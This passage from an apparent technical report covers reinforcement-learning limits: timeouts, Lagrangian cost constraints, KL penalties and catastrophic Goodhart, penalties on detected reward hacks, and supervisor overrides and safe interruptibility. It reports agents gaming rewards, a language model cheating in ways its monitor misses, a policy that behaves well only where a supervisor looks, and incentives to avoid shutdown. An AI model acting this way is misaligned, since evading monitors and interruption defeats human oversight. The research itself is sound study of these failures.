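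In 300-step episodes, the time-aware Hopper also learned to throw itself forwards just before time ran out, which the team call a "photo finish". This is the right behaviour if the task is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued.

Evolutionary algorithms can find a similar trick. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Karl Sims bred simulated creatures in 1994 for their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or slither, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault. A creature can only fall from its full height once, so falling would presumably have earned a much lower score in a longer test. Sims prevented the trick by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

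For tasks that should continue indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and the two-legged walker in 300-step episodes and then tested them for up to a million steps. The versions with partial-episode bootstrapping did significantly better than ordinary PPO. Even after training in 200-step episodes, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. The agents trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and the version with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets in a 1,000-step test.

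Mishandled time limits also appear to explain an earlier finding about replay buffers, in which many algorithms store past experience to train on repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that learning deteriorated if the buffer was too large. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result in the same grid world, but when they continued bootstrapping at the time limit, learning became much faster and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. They argue that old records of timeouts become misleading because an agent runs out of time in different places as its behaviour changes.

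This is strong evidence that the clock was responsible, since the comparisons changed little else. The small puzzles and the cube task were designed to expose the problem, but Hopper and the walker were existing benchmarks that other researchers routinely used. Pardo and colleagues also explain why agents that ignore the clock often do tolerably well. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, or the distance travelled may reveal how much time has passed. A low discount factor also helps. With a factor of 0.8, the balanced pole is worth 5 without a time limit and about 4.5 with ten steps left.

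### The error in current software

OpenAI Gym, long the standard library for such tasks, did not clearly separate termination from truncation. By default, it imposed a time limit on its tasks and reported a timeout as a termination, so Pardo and colleagues had to remove this feature before they could test their correction. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two separate signals after every step, "terminated" and "truncated". In *Jaxnasium*, Ponse, Plaat and Moerland (2026) present a newer library that does the same for simulations on graphics processors. They note that the older library Gymnax has returned separate signals since version 1.0.

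The program must also keep the state that the two signals refer to. Software that runs many simulations at once usually restarts each one automatically, so the observation it returns after the last step already belongs to the next episode. For a robot halfway up a hill, a program that bootstrapped from that observation would use the value of the starting position instead. Jaxnasium therefore stores the final observation separately.

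Researchers still find errors in how timeouts are handled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. Sabatini and colleagues at ETH Zurich found this kind of error in Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer and had consistently failed to match PPO when researchers trained legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They attribute the failure to mishandled timeouts, badly scaled exploration and slow propagation of rewards, and credit investigations from 2025 with helping to expose these causes.

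Their repair stores the last observation before the restart and whether the episode timed out or failed. Storing a finished value estimate would be simpler, but the algorithm might reuse it many times, and it would go out of date as the policy changed. With all their changes, Soft Actor-Critic matched PPO's rewards on seven robots, using reward functions designed for PPO. Because these comparisons test the changes together, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the time-limit repair.

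Programmers can also make the opposite mistake of bootstrapping past a real termination, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most common error in computing returns. The value estimate then includes rewards the agent can never collect, so it may greatly understate how much reward a fall loses. A careless repair could introduce this bug by bootstrapping at every restart, including restarts after a fall. Such bugs make the agent learn badly but seldom crash the program. The textbook suggests checking that the target after a real termination exactly equals the last reward.

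Another way to reduce the error is to let the simulation run past its time limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how far. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, the rewards missing after n extra steps are worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping this below 1 takes 459 extra steps. That is practical if the simulation needs little compute, but it makes restarts less frequent, and frequent restarts were the reason for the time limit. Language models also work under length limits, and in one training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before it was complete.

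### The humanoid that slid on its hips

Removing an early ending can also change the task. In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) sought a collection of different ways for a simulated humanoid to move, rather than a single best one. Their algorithm sorts policies by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground and keeps the best policy it finds for each combination. In one jumping gait, for example, the left foot was down 30 percent of the time and the right foot 22 percent. The standard reward favours forward progress and stability and discourages energy use.

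The team wondered what their algorithm would find without the usual rule that ends the episode when the torso drops too low. They expected some combinations to remain empty, since it seemed impossible for a robot to walk with zero foot contact, meaning a foot never touched the ground. They told Dharna and colleagues that the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air as if gliding. Both feet had a contact time close to zero. An earlier search for varied gaits had produced something similar, a six-legged robot that turned upside down and moved quickly without using its feet.

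The height rule made training easier, but it also required staying upright, which a reward for moving forwards does not. Without the rule, sliding was a legitimate way to score. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim. For a team collecting unusual gaits, it was a discovery, but anyone who wanted a walking robot would call it an exploit and either restore the rule or add the requirement to the reward.

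The account gives no speed for the sliding gait, so it is unclear how the gait compared with walking. The algorithm was also searching for variety, so its success does not establish that an agent trained only for reward would have stopped using its feet.

### Limits set by processors and memory

Simulated tasks can also end when a program reaches a limit on computing resources. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which researchers were using GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, and limited each candidate program's processor time to stop any that would otherwise run for ever. GenProg instead produced programs that slept for ever. A sleeping program does no computation, so these programs never finished but never reached the limit either. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

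Memory was the limiting resource in a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. Most were conventional programs that searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. It took the board as input and computed the coordinates of its move with an exponential function, which allowed them to be enormous.

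The algorithm found that it could win many games by immediately playing on a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the new move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If a program stored each square of a rectangular board in one byte, a move a million squares away in both directions would require a trillion bytes, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

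This exploit depended on reward, constraint and hardware together. Selection favoured wins, the rules counted an opponent's crash as a win, and the opponents had finite memory for an infinite board. The crash interrupted the game from outside, as a time limit does, but the tournament recorded it as a real result. Replaying crashed games would have removed the incentive, as would requiring each move to fall within some distance of an earlier one. The other students could also have prevented the crashes by storing a list of occupied squares instead of the whole board. A distant move would then have used no more memory than a near one and would only have wasted a turn.

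Lehman and colleagues selected this story for their collection as one of the most striking of 90 submissions. The story does not include the number of games won this way.

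## Limits written into the training objective as penalties

A limit enforced by a penalty holds only if the penalty is large enough, unlike a time limit, which ends a run whatever the agent is doing. In robotics, the training program often adjusts the size of the penalty during training, but the adjustments can lag so badly that the agent alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious. Developers often train language models with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this penalty can be far too weak if the reward greatly overrates some rare text. Penalizing a model for detected cheating can leave it cheating in ways that its monitor misses.

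### Constrained decision processes

The designers of the hypothetical vacuum cleaner arbitrarily chose a penalty of 10 points per collision. If they had chosen 1, the vacuum cleaner would have earned 7 points per cycle by driving blindly into the furniture every 8 seconds. Designers usually find it easier to decide how many collisions are tolerable than how many points to deduct for each one.

A constrained decision process lets designers state the tolerable amount directly. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for touching a hazard. Write J(π) for the value of policy π and J_C(π) for its average total cost per episode. The task is then to

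maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the example of wear and tear on a robot. No list of forbidden actions would prevent it, so the robot has to learn which behaviour wears it out.

The most common method turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the training program find the right size. The policy trains to increase

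J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price per unit of cost. After measuring the policy's cost, the program updates the price:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K × (J_C − d)).

The penalty weight rises while the constrained quantity is above its limit and falls while that quantity is below it, but the weight never drops below zero. The step size K sets how fast the weight changes.

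The table follows a hypothetical robot with a cost limit of 25. In each round of training, pursuing reward raises its cost by 10 and each unit of λ lowers it by 10, so the cost would hold steady if λ were exactly 1. The step size is 0.04, and the robot starts at the limit with λ at zero. The last column shows the same robot under a modified rule, explained below.

| Round | Cost | λ after the update | Cost under the modified rule |
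|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 0.40 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 41.0 | 1.04 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 1.66 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 34.0 | 2.02 | 27.2 |
| 6 | 23.7 | 1.97 | 26.3 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 1.53 | 25.8 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 0.88 | 25.5 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 0.28 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 0.00 | 25.2 |

The cost passes the limit in round 2, but the penalty weight does not reach 1 until round 3, when the cost is already 41. The weight keeps rising until round 5 because the cost is still too high, and at 2.02 it is twice what it should be. The cost falls to 8.7, and the robot presumably gives up a lot of reward. By then the weight is falling again, and in round 11 the cost rises back over the limit.

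The average cost over the ten rounds is 24.9, just within the limit, but four of the ten policies exceed it by 9 to 16. This matters because engineers deploy one policy, usually the last, rather than the average. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares methods with a guarantee for the final policy. Some of these guarantees require a lot of computation. For two of them, the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the number by 64.

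The oscillation is a fault because nothing rewards the agent for oscillating. Each upswing, however, happens because the penalised behaviour earns more reward than it loses while the penalty is low. The oscillation requires both a reward that encourages this behaviour and a constraint that responds late.

### Why the multiplier lags

Stooke and colleagues explain the lag with control theory. Unless the multiplier hits zero, it equals its starting value plus K times the sum of all past excesses, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps growing as long as any excess remains, so it is largest when the cost comes back down to the limit. In a regular oscillation, the multiplier therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, after the cost does. They found this lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200.

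They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which showed that the method behaves like a weight on a spring. For a policy with a single adjustable number x, and with g(x) for the excess cost, the equation of motion is

x″ + a·x′ + K·g(x)·g′(x) = 0.

The last term acts like a spring, pulling the cost back towards the limit. The coefficient a acts like friction, and depends on how sharply the reward and cost functions bend as x changes. For the robot in the table, a is zero, so its swings never die down.

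Adding a penalty proportional to the current excess provides the missing damping. A penalty of strength β raises a by β·g′(x)², which is never negative. The modified rule in the table's last column adds 0.1 times the current excess to the price. The cost still jumps to 35 in round 2, but the excess then shrinks by 40 percent every round.

The full rule also has a derivative term, which responds to how much the cost has just risen:

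λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × running total of excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost).

This is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, one of the most widely used devices in engineering. The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues made it respond only to rises in cost, so that it would not hold back an improvement. The integral term is necessary because without it the cost could settle permanently above the limit.

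### Tests in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI in which a robot crosses a floor to reach a goal. The software scatters hazards at random, often on the direct route. Touching a hazard adds to the cost but need not slow the robot down, so the quickest routes tend to have a high cost. The robot earns a little reward for approaching the goal and a lot for reaching it. A new goal then appears, and this repeats until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. The robots range from a simple point to a dog-like machine with 12 joints.

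With the standard multiplier, the cost (the quantity being limited) oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the tasks. A larger step size reduced the oscillations but eventually lowered the return. At a step size of 0.1, the multiplier swung so widely that many updates targeted either reward or cost almost exclusively. A step size of 0.001 with a proportional term damped most of the oscillation and kept the multiplier fairly steady, so the robot could learn to increase its reward in every round.

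To compare settings, Stooke and colleagues added up how far the cost exceeded the limit over a whole training run. In all four tasks they examined this way, the proportional term reduced the total for step sizes below 0.1. Each result was an average of only four runs, but the improvement held across a wide range of settings. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, though they warn that this term may be prone to instability.

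They also addressed a simpler problem. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the right penalty weight becomes ten times larger and the old step sizes for adjusting it are too small. They rescaled the penalty by comparing how strongly the reward and the constraint were each changing the policy. In the simplest task, learning then went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

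### Multipliers since 2020

In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried PID control on Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25 and still saw oscillations. They point out that the running total of past excesses grows very quickly if the limit is tight and the untrained policy is unsafe, so they replaced it with a weighted average. An average can't build up in the same way, but it stops rising once it equals the current excess, whereas a total keeps rising until the excess is gone. Their complete method broke the limit less often than most rivals and earned more reward. It also changed how the agent estimated costs and chose actions, so averaging accounts for only part of the improvement.

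Robots often have to obey several limits at once. *LOCU* (2026) describes a test that applied several constraints to the same policy, with PID settings similar to those of Stooke and colleagues. Only a narrow range of settings, such as an integral step size of 0.001, kept the costs reasonably close to their limits. The test covered a single task, but it suggests that the robustness seen with one limit may not carry over to several.

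A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state, although a robot near a cliff may need a higher one. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This makes the oscillations worse, partly because the network generalises from hazards to nearby safe states and sets the multiplier too high there. The paper proposes adding a penalty that responds to violations immediately, much as a proportional term does.

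Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difficulty to the objective itself. For a fixed policy, J − λ(J_C − d) is linear in the multiplier λ. Minimizing it exactly therefore sets λ to zero when the cost is below the limit and to its maximum allowed value when the cost is above it. Updating λ in small steps softens this all-or-nothing response but causes the delay. The team changed the objective so that the best λ varies smoothly, and met their limits on average cost in all six settings they tried. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) keeps the controller but uses it to estimate and cancel disturbances. Its method includes the standard and PID rules as special cases, and was tested only in simulation.

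There is good evidence that a faster response reduces the oscillation when there is one limit. The problem remains open when there are several limits or a separate penalty weight for each state.

### Rare disasters within an average

Even a perfectly steady multiplier enforces only the limit the designers wrote down, which is usually a limit on average cost. Suppose one robot has a cost of 25 in every episode. Another has no cost in 39 of every 40 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other. Its average is 1,000/40 = 25, so both robots meet a limit of 25. If the second robot earns slightly more reward, training will select its behavior.

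This is worse in practice because the program has to estimate the average from a sample. In a batch of 20 episodes, the second robot has about a 60 percent chance of no disaster (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60). The measured average is then zero, and the program lowers the penalty weight. If the batch contains one disaster, the measured average is 50 and the program raises the weight, even though the policy may not have changed.

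An average is the right measure for gearbox wear, where damage adds up and the order hardly matters, but a poor one for a collision that could destroy the robot. An alternative is conditional value-at-risk, which averages the cost of only the worst episodes. Over the worst tenth of episodes, the steady robot still has an average cost of 25, while the other has an average of 250, because its worst four episodes in every 40 are one disaster and three harmless ones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind was good at avoiding violations but lost a lot of reward.

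Other designers prevent particular actions instead of pricing them, which is the subject of the next section.

### A penalty for drifting from the original model

For language models, the most familiar penalty discourages change. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted a model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People chose the best of four continuations, and the team trained a reward model, a second neural network, to predict their choices. The language model then trained to raise the score it received from the reward model. That score is trustworthy only for text similar to what people judged, so the team subtracted a penalty:

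objective = average reward − β × KL(π, ρ).

Here ρ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from ρ:

KL(π, ρ) = sum over all texts of π(text) × log(π(text)/ρ(text)).

It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability. With natural logarithms, as here, its unit is the nat. (The team trained with PPO, but its limit on each update is no substitute for the penalty, because many small updates can still take a model a long way.)

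The best policy under this objective gives each text a probability proportional to ρ(text) × e^(reward/β). The penalty coefficient β therefore determines how much extra reward offsets a text's lower probability under the original model. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, a text that was originally a million times less likely than another must score 1.4 points more to become equally likely. The team scaled rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output, so a difference of 1.4 points is substantial but not extraordinary.

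The KL penalty also kept the text readable. The team asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. When they removed it in a test that automatically rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Runs with the same β often ended at different distances from the original model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. The program raised β by up to 2 percent per update when the model was too far from the original and lowered it when the model was too close. This resembles the way a Lagrange multiplier is adjusted to enforce a limit, here a limit on distance.

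Keeping a model close to the original does not help if the reward is already wrong for outputs the original produces. In the summarising tasks, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 percent of the time. Copying did make the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were also using it, without noticing, as a quick check of accuracy. The KL penalty did little to prevent copying because the original model sometimes copied too.

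### The sign-reversal bug

During the same project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and the model began to produce the text that labellers would rate lowest. The team had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this output stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. That sounds as if it should have made matters worse, by rewarding the model for moving away from natural language. The likely explanation is that the program handled the reward and penalty as one combined score, so that the two reversals cancelled for the penalty but not for the reward. Writing D for the drift term whose average is the KL divergence, the possibilities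 are:

| Program | Score | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − βD | Fluent, highly rated |
| Whole score reversed | −(r − βD) = −r + βD | Gibberish |
| Whole score and penalty reversed | −(r + βD) = −r − βD | Fluent, badly rated |

In the last row, the model still loses points for drifting from natural language. This penalty worked as intended, but it made the failure worse by keeping the output coherent enough to be offensive, which gibberish would not have been.

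The sign error was a programming fault, but training selected the explicit text because the faulty program rewarded it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. The labellers saw the text during training and could have stopped it if they had been given a similar mechanism.

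### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty can also fail when every sign is correct. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can prevent this depends on how extreme the reward model's rare mistakes are.

Suppose a particular text has a probability of one in a billion under the original model, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. The language model now shifts just enough to write that text once in every thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before. The increase in KL is approximately

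0.001 × log(0.001/0.000000001) − 0.001 = 0.0138 − 0.001 ≈ 0.013.

The average reward rises by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, although 999 answers in 1,000 are no better than before. At β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts only 0.0013 points, and β would have to exceed about 780 for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

The KL divergence is so small because it weights the change in each text's probability by how often the new model produces that text. A text that has become a million times more likely still adds little if the model seldom produces it. But a large enough error in the reward for a rare text can dominate the average reward.

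Whether a model can gain a lot of reward for a small penalty depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Each row of the table shows a 10-point increase in average reward, achieved with higher-scoring texts than in the row before. The heavy-tailed column is based on a probability of 1/t³ that the original model's reward exceeds t, and the light-tailed column is based on a probability of e⁻ᵗ.

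| Reward of the rare texts | Share of answers needed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When rewards have a heavy tail, a model can achieve the same gain in average reward with less and less KL divergence by shifting probability to texts with higher and higher rewards. This shift hardly changes the KL divergence when the tail is light, because the texts become rarer as fast as their rewards grow.

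A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The main theorem applies when the rewards of the original model's texts are heavy-tailed with a finite average and the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models. Under these conditions, for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, there is a policy with a higher reward and a smaller divergence. If the true quality of the texts is light-tailed, the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward. In that case, the average quality of such policies' texts approaches a level no higher than the original model's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

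The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training under a fixed β would more likely let both the reward and the KL grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about programs that hold the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' did. They argue from a toy model, not from experiments, that once rewards are large, a model with a fixed amount of KL may gain more by making its hacks more extreme than by using any of that KL to improve quality.

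No real reward model strictly meets the condition, because a model that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of inputs and therefore a highest score. It could still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one outlier made the larger model's results on random strings ambiguous.

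They also searched deliberately for strings that the larger reward model overrated. Writing the best one they found in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points while adding about 13 nats of KL. Unlike in the example, the gain in reward is far too small to justify the added KL. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it cannot rule out worse errors, and two models are a small sample.

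Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a reward model safe, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty improves the quality of answers without limit, but only if quality has no upper bound and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that real errors are independent. Suppose the reward model judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest scores will then go to mediocre answers that the model overrated by chance, even if no error is extremely large.

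Gao and colleagues had earlier found that quality declines when a model trains too hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think dependent errors are the best explanation, but OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

### Penalties for detected reward hacks

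Penalising the hacks themselves is more direct, and can work if the penalty covers every hack. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. An agent trained on this count hid dirt under rugs and never took any to the bin.

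Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the agent hid a piece of dirt, or was still carrying one when time ran out. Hiding a piece added only 1 to the sensor's count, so it now lost points overall. The retrained agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. In this grid the cost measures the deception exactly, because any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's possession:

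gain in sensor count = pieces delivered + pieces hidden or still carried.

Besides adding the penalty, the retraining gave the agent 800 episodes instead of 500 and drew half of every training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the original level. The penalty removed the agent's reason to hide dirt, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn to deliver it. The experiment used only one layout.

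For most tasks nobody can list every hack in advance, so developers rely on a monitor that detects some of them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or cheat on in several ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. Without any intervention, the model came to cheat in the detectable way most of the time. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped doing so but cheated in an undetected way in about 26 percent of its attempts.

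Larger penalties gave a similar result, as expected, because an undetected hack incurs no penalty. A developer who looked only at the monitor's reports would have concluded that the model was honest. The reversing vacuum cleaner also avoided its penalty because its collisions went undetected. In six smaller tests with a much smaller model, discarding the detected hacks from the training data worked no better than penalising them.

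Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors that would produce this outcome, and their monitors were simple rules with obvious gaps. Their experiments show that penalties can lead to hacking that monitors don't detect, but they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

Ward and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model learn from each attempt. They add two sets of new parameters. Detected hacks change only one set, which they delete after training. On the arithmetic puzzles, this reduced all forms of cheating to almost zero, including those the monitor could not detect. Detected hacks still earned reward during training, so the model was not pushed towards undetected ones. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.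 But the deleted parameters can also contain some of what the model learned about the real task, and Ward and colleagues report that their method often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty.

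## Actions overridden by filters, supervisors and off-switches

An agent that is penalized for exceeding a limit can still exceed it. Where that is unacceptable, engineers add a way to override the agent, such as a filter that replaces dangerous commands or a person with an off-switch. When an override happens, the machine executes a different action from the one the policy chose, but training continues. Depending on the algorithm, the agent may learn as if nobody had intervened, learn to avoid whoever intervenes, or come to rely on the intervention.

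*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it receives no reward. Trying to fetch a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The reward was right for the task and so was rescuing the robot from the rain, but together they give the robot an incentive to stay in and sort, even though its designers consider fetching more important.

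### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe all such arrangements with one model. A modified-action decision process is the ordinary learning loop with one added rule,

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this equals π(a | s), the policy's own probability for that action.

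Action masking is a simple case. It removes the forbidden actions and rescales the rest:

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z for a permitted action, and 0 for a forbidden one,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. Suppose a policy turns left with probability 0.5, goes straight with 0.3 and turns right with 0.2. If a wall makes left forbidden, Z is 0.5, and the robot goes straight with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4.

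The rule can depend on the whole policy as well as on the action it picks, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the neural network before letting the agent proceed. Hardware can modify actions too. A damaged motor may no longer perform some movements, and compressing a policy to fit a small processor can change which action it selects.

### Why the update rule matters

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

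r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The formula uses the best action whether or not the machine would have executed it. Sarsa, another classic algorithm, uses one particular next action instead of the best one:

r + γ × Q(s′, a′).

The Sarsa algorithm updates its value estimates using the agent's next action. Normally the machine executes the action the policy picks, but an override can make the two differ, so the programmer has to choose which one the update uses. Langlois and Everitt call the version that uses the policy's action Virtual Sarsa and the version that uses the executed action Empirical Sarsa.

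Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa provably converge on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. Empirical Sarsa does not always converge. When it does, its estimates include the reward lost to future overrides, so it avoids states where they happen. However, it still picks its current action as though that action were certain to be carried out.

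Evolution strategies, which are related to the algorithms that evolved circuits at Sussex, use only the total reward and assume nothing about what happens between the policy's choice and that reward. They therefore favour any policy that scores well despite the override, including one that only looks harmless to the supervisor.

All of this assumes that the program records the action the machine executed. If it records the action the policy proposed instead, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning accounts for it as it would for a wall or a slippery floor. The choice of which action to record can therefore determine whether an agent learns to avoid its supervisor.

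### A supervisor that checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work either in a simulation or in reality, but one time in ten the environment sends it to the other. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3 respectively. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which earns it −3.

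Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column of the table gives the average reward, calculated from the rules of the task, and the bottom row shows the honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborts | −2.6 |
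| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| None (honest policy) | Reality | Completes properly | Completes properly | 1.8 |

Q-learning kept attempting an exploit that the supervisor blocked nearly every time. The blocked attempts were recorded as aborts, so they lowered the agent's estimate for aborting and did not change its estimate for exploiting. During training the agent also took a random action one time in ten, so about one check in 15 found nothing wrong, and the exploit then went through and earned 3 points.

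Evolution strategies needed far more training data but found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well only where the supervisor looks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern a "treacherous turn". Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here despite its terrible score, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward is flawed. In this report's terms, the evolved policy is an exploit and Q-learning's repeated aborts are a fault, since the aborts earn no reward.

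The task has only three working states and was designed to make the algorithms behave differently. It shows that the update rule can make this much difference, but it does not show how often large neural networks would learn the deceptive policy.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that neither resists interruptions nor seeks them. Their first step was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, instead of as an event in the world. When an operator presses the button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, which might make it stop or back away from a cliff. Its actual behaviour is then a mixture:

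INT(π)(a | s) = θ × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a | s).

Here π_INT is the interruption policy, I(s) is the probability that the agent should be interrupted in situation s, and θ is the probability that such an interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 while the agent's own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent should eventually act as if it will never be interrupted again, however often it has been interrupted before.

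The factor θ makes the off-switch fail sometimes, which is necessary because an agent that is always stopped at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it. One schedule covered by the proofs lets an interruption fail with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 10 percent on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. Such failures are awkward for an emergency stop, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

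They prove that Q-learning satisfies the definition and that Sarsa does not. Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put for 0.9 per step or move on for 1. In the second state, it earns 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying put is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If at least half the interruptions succeed, moving on is worth less than 1.75.

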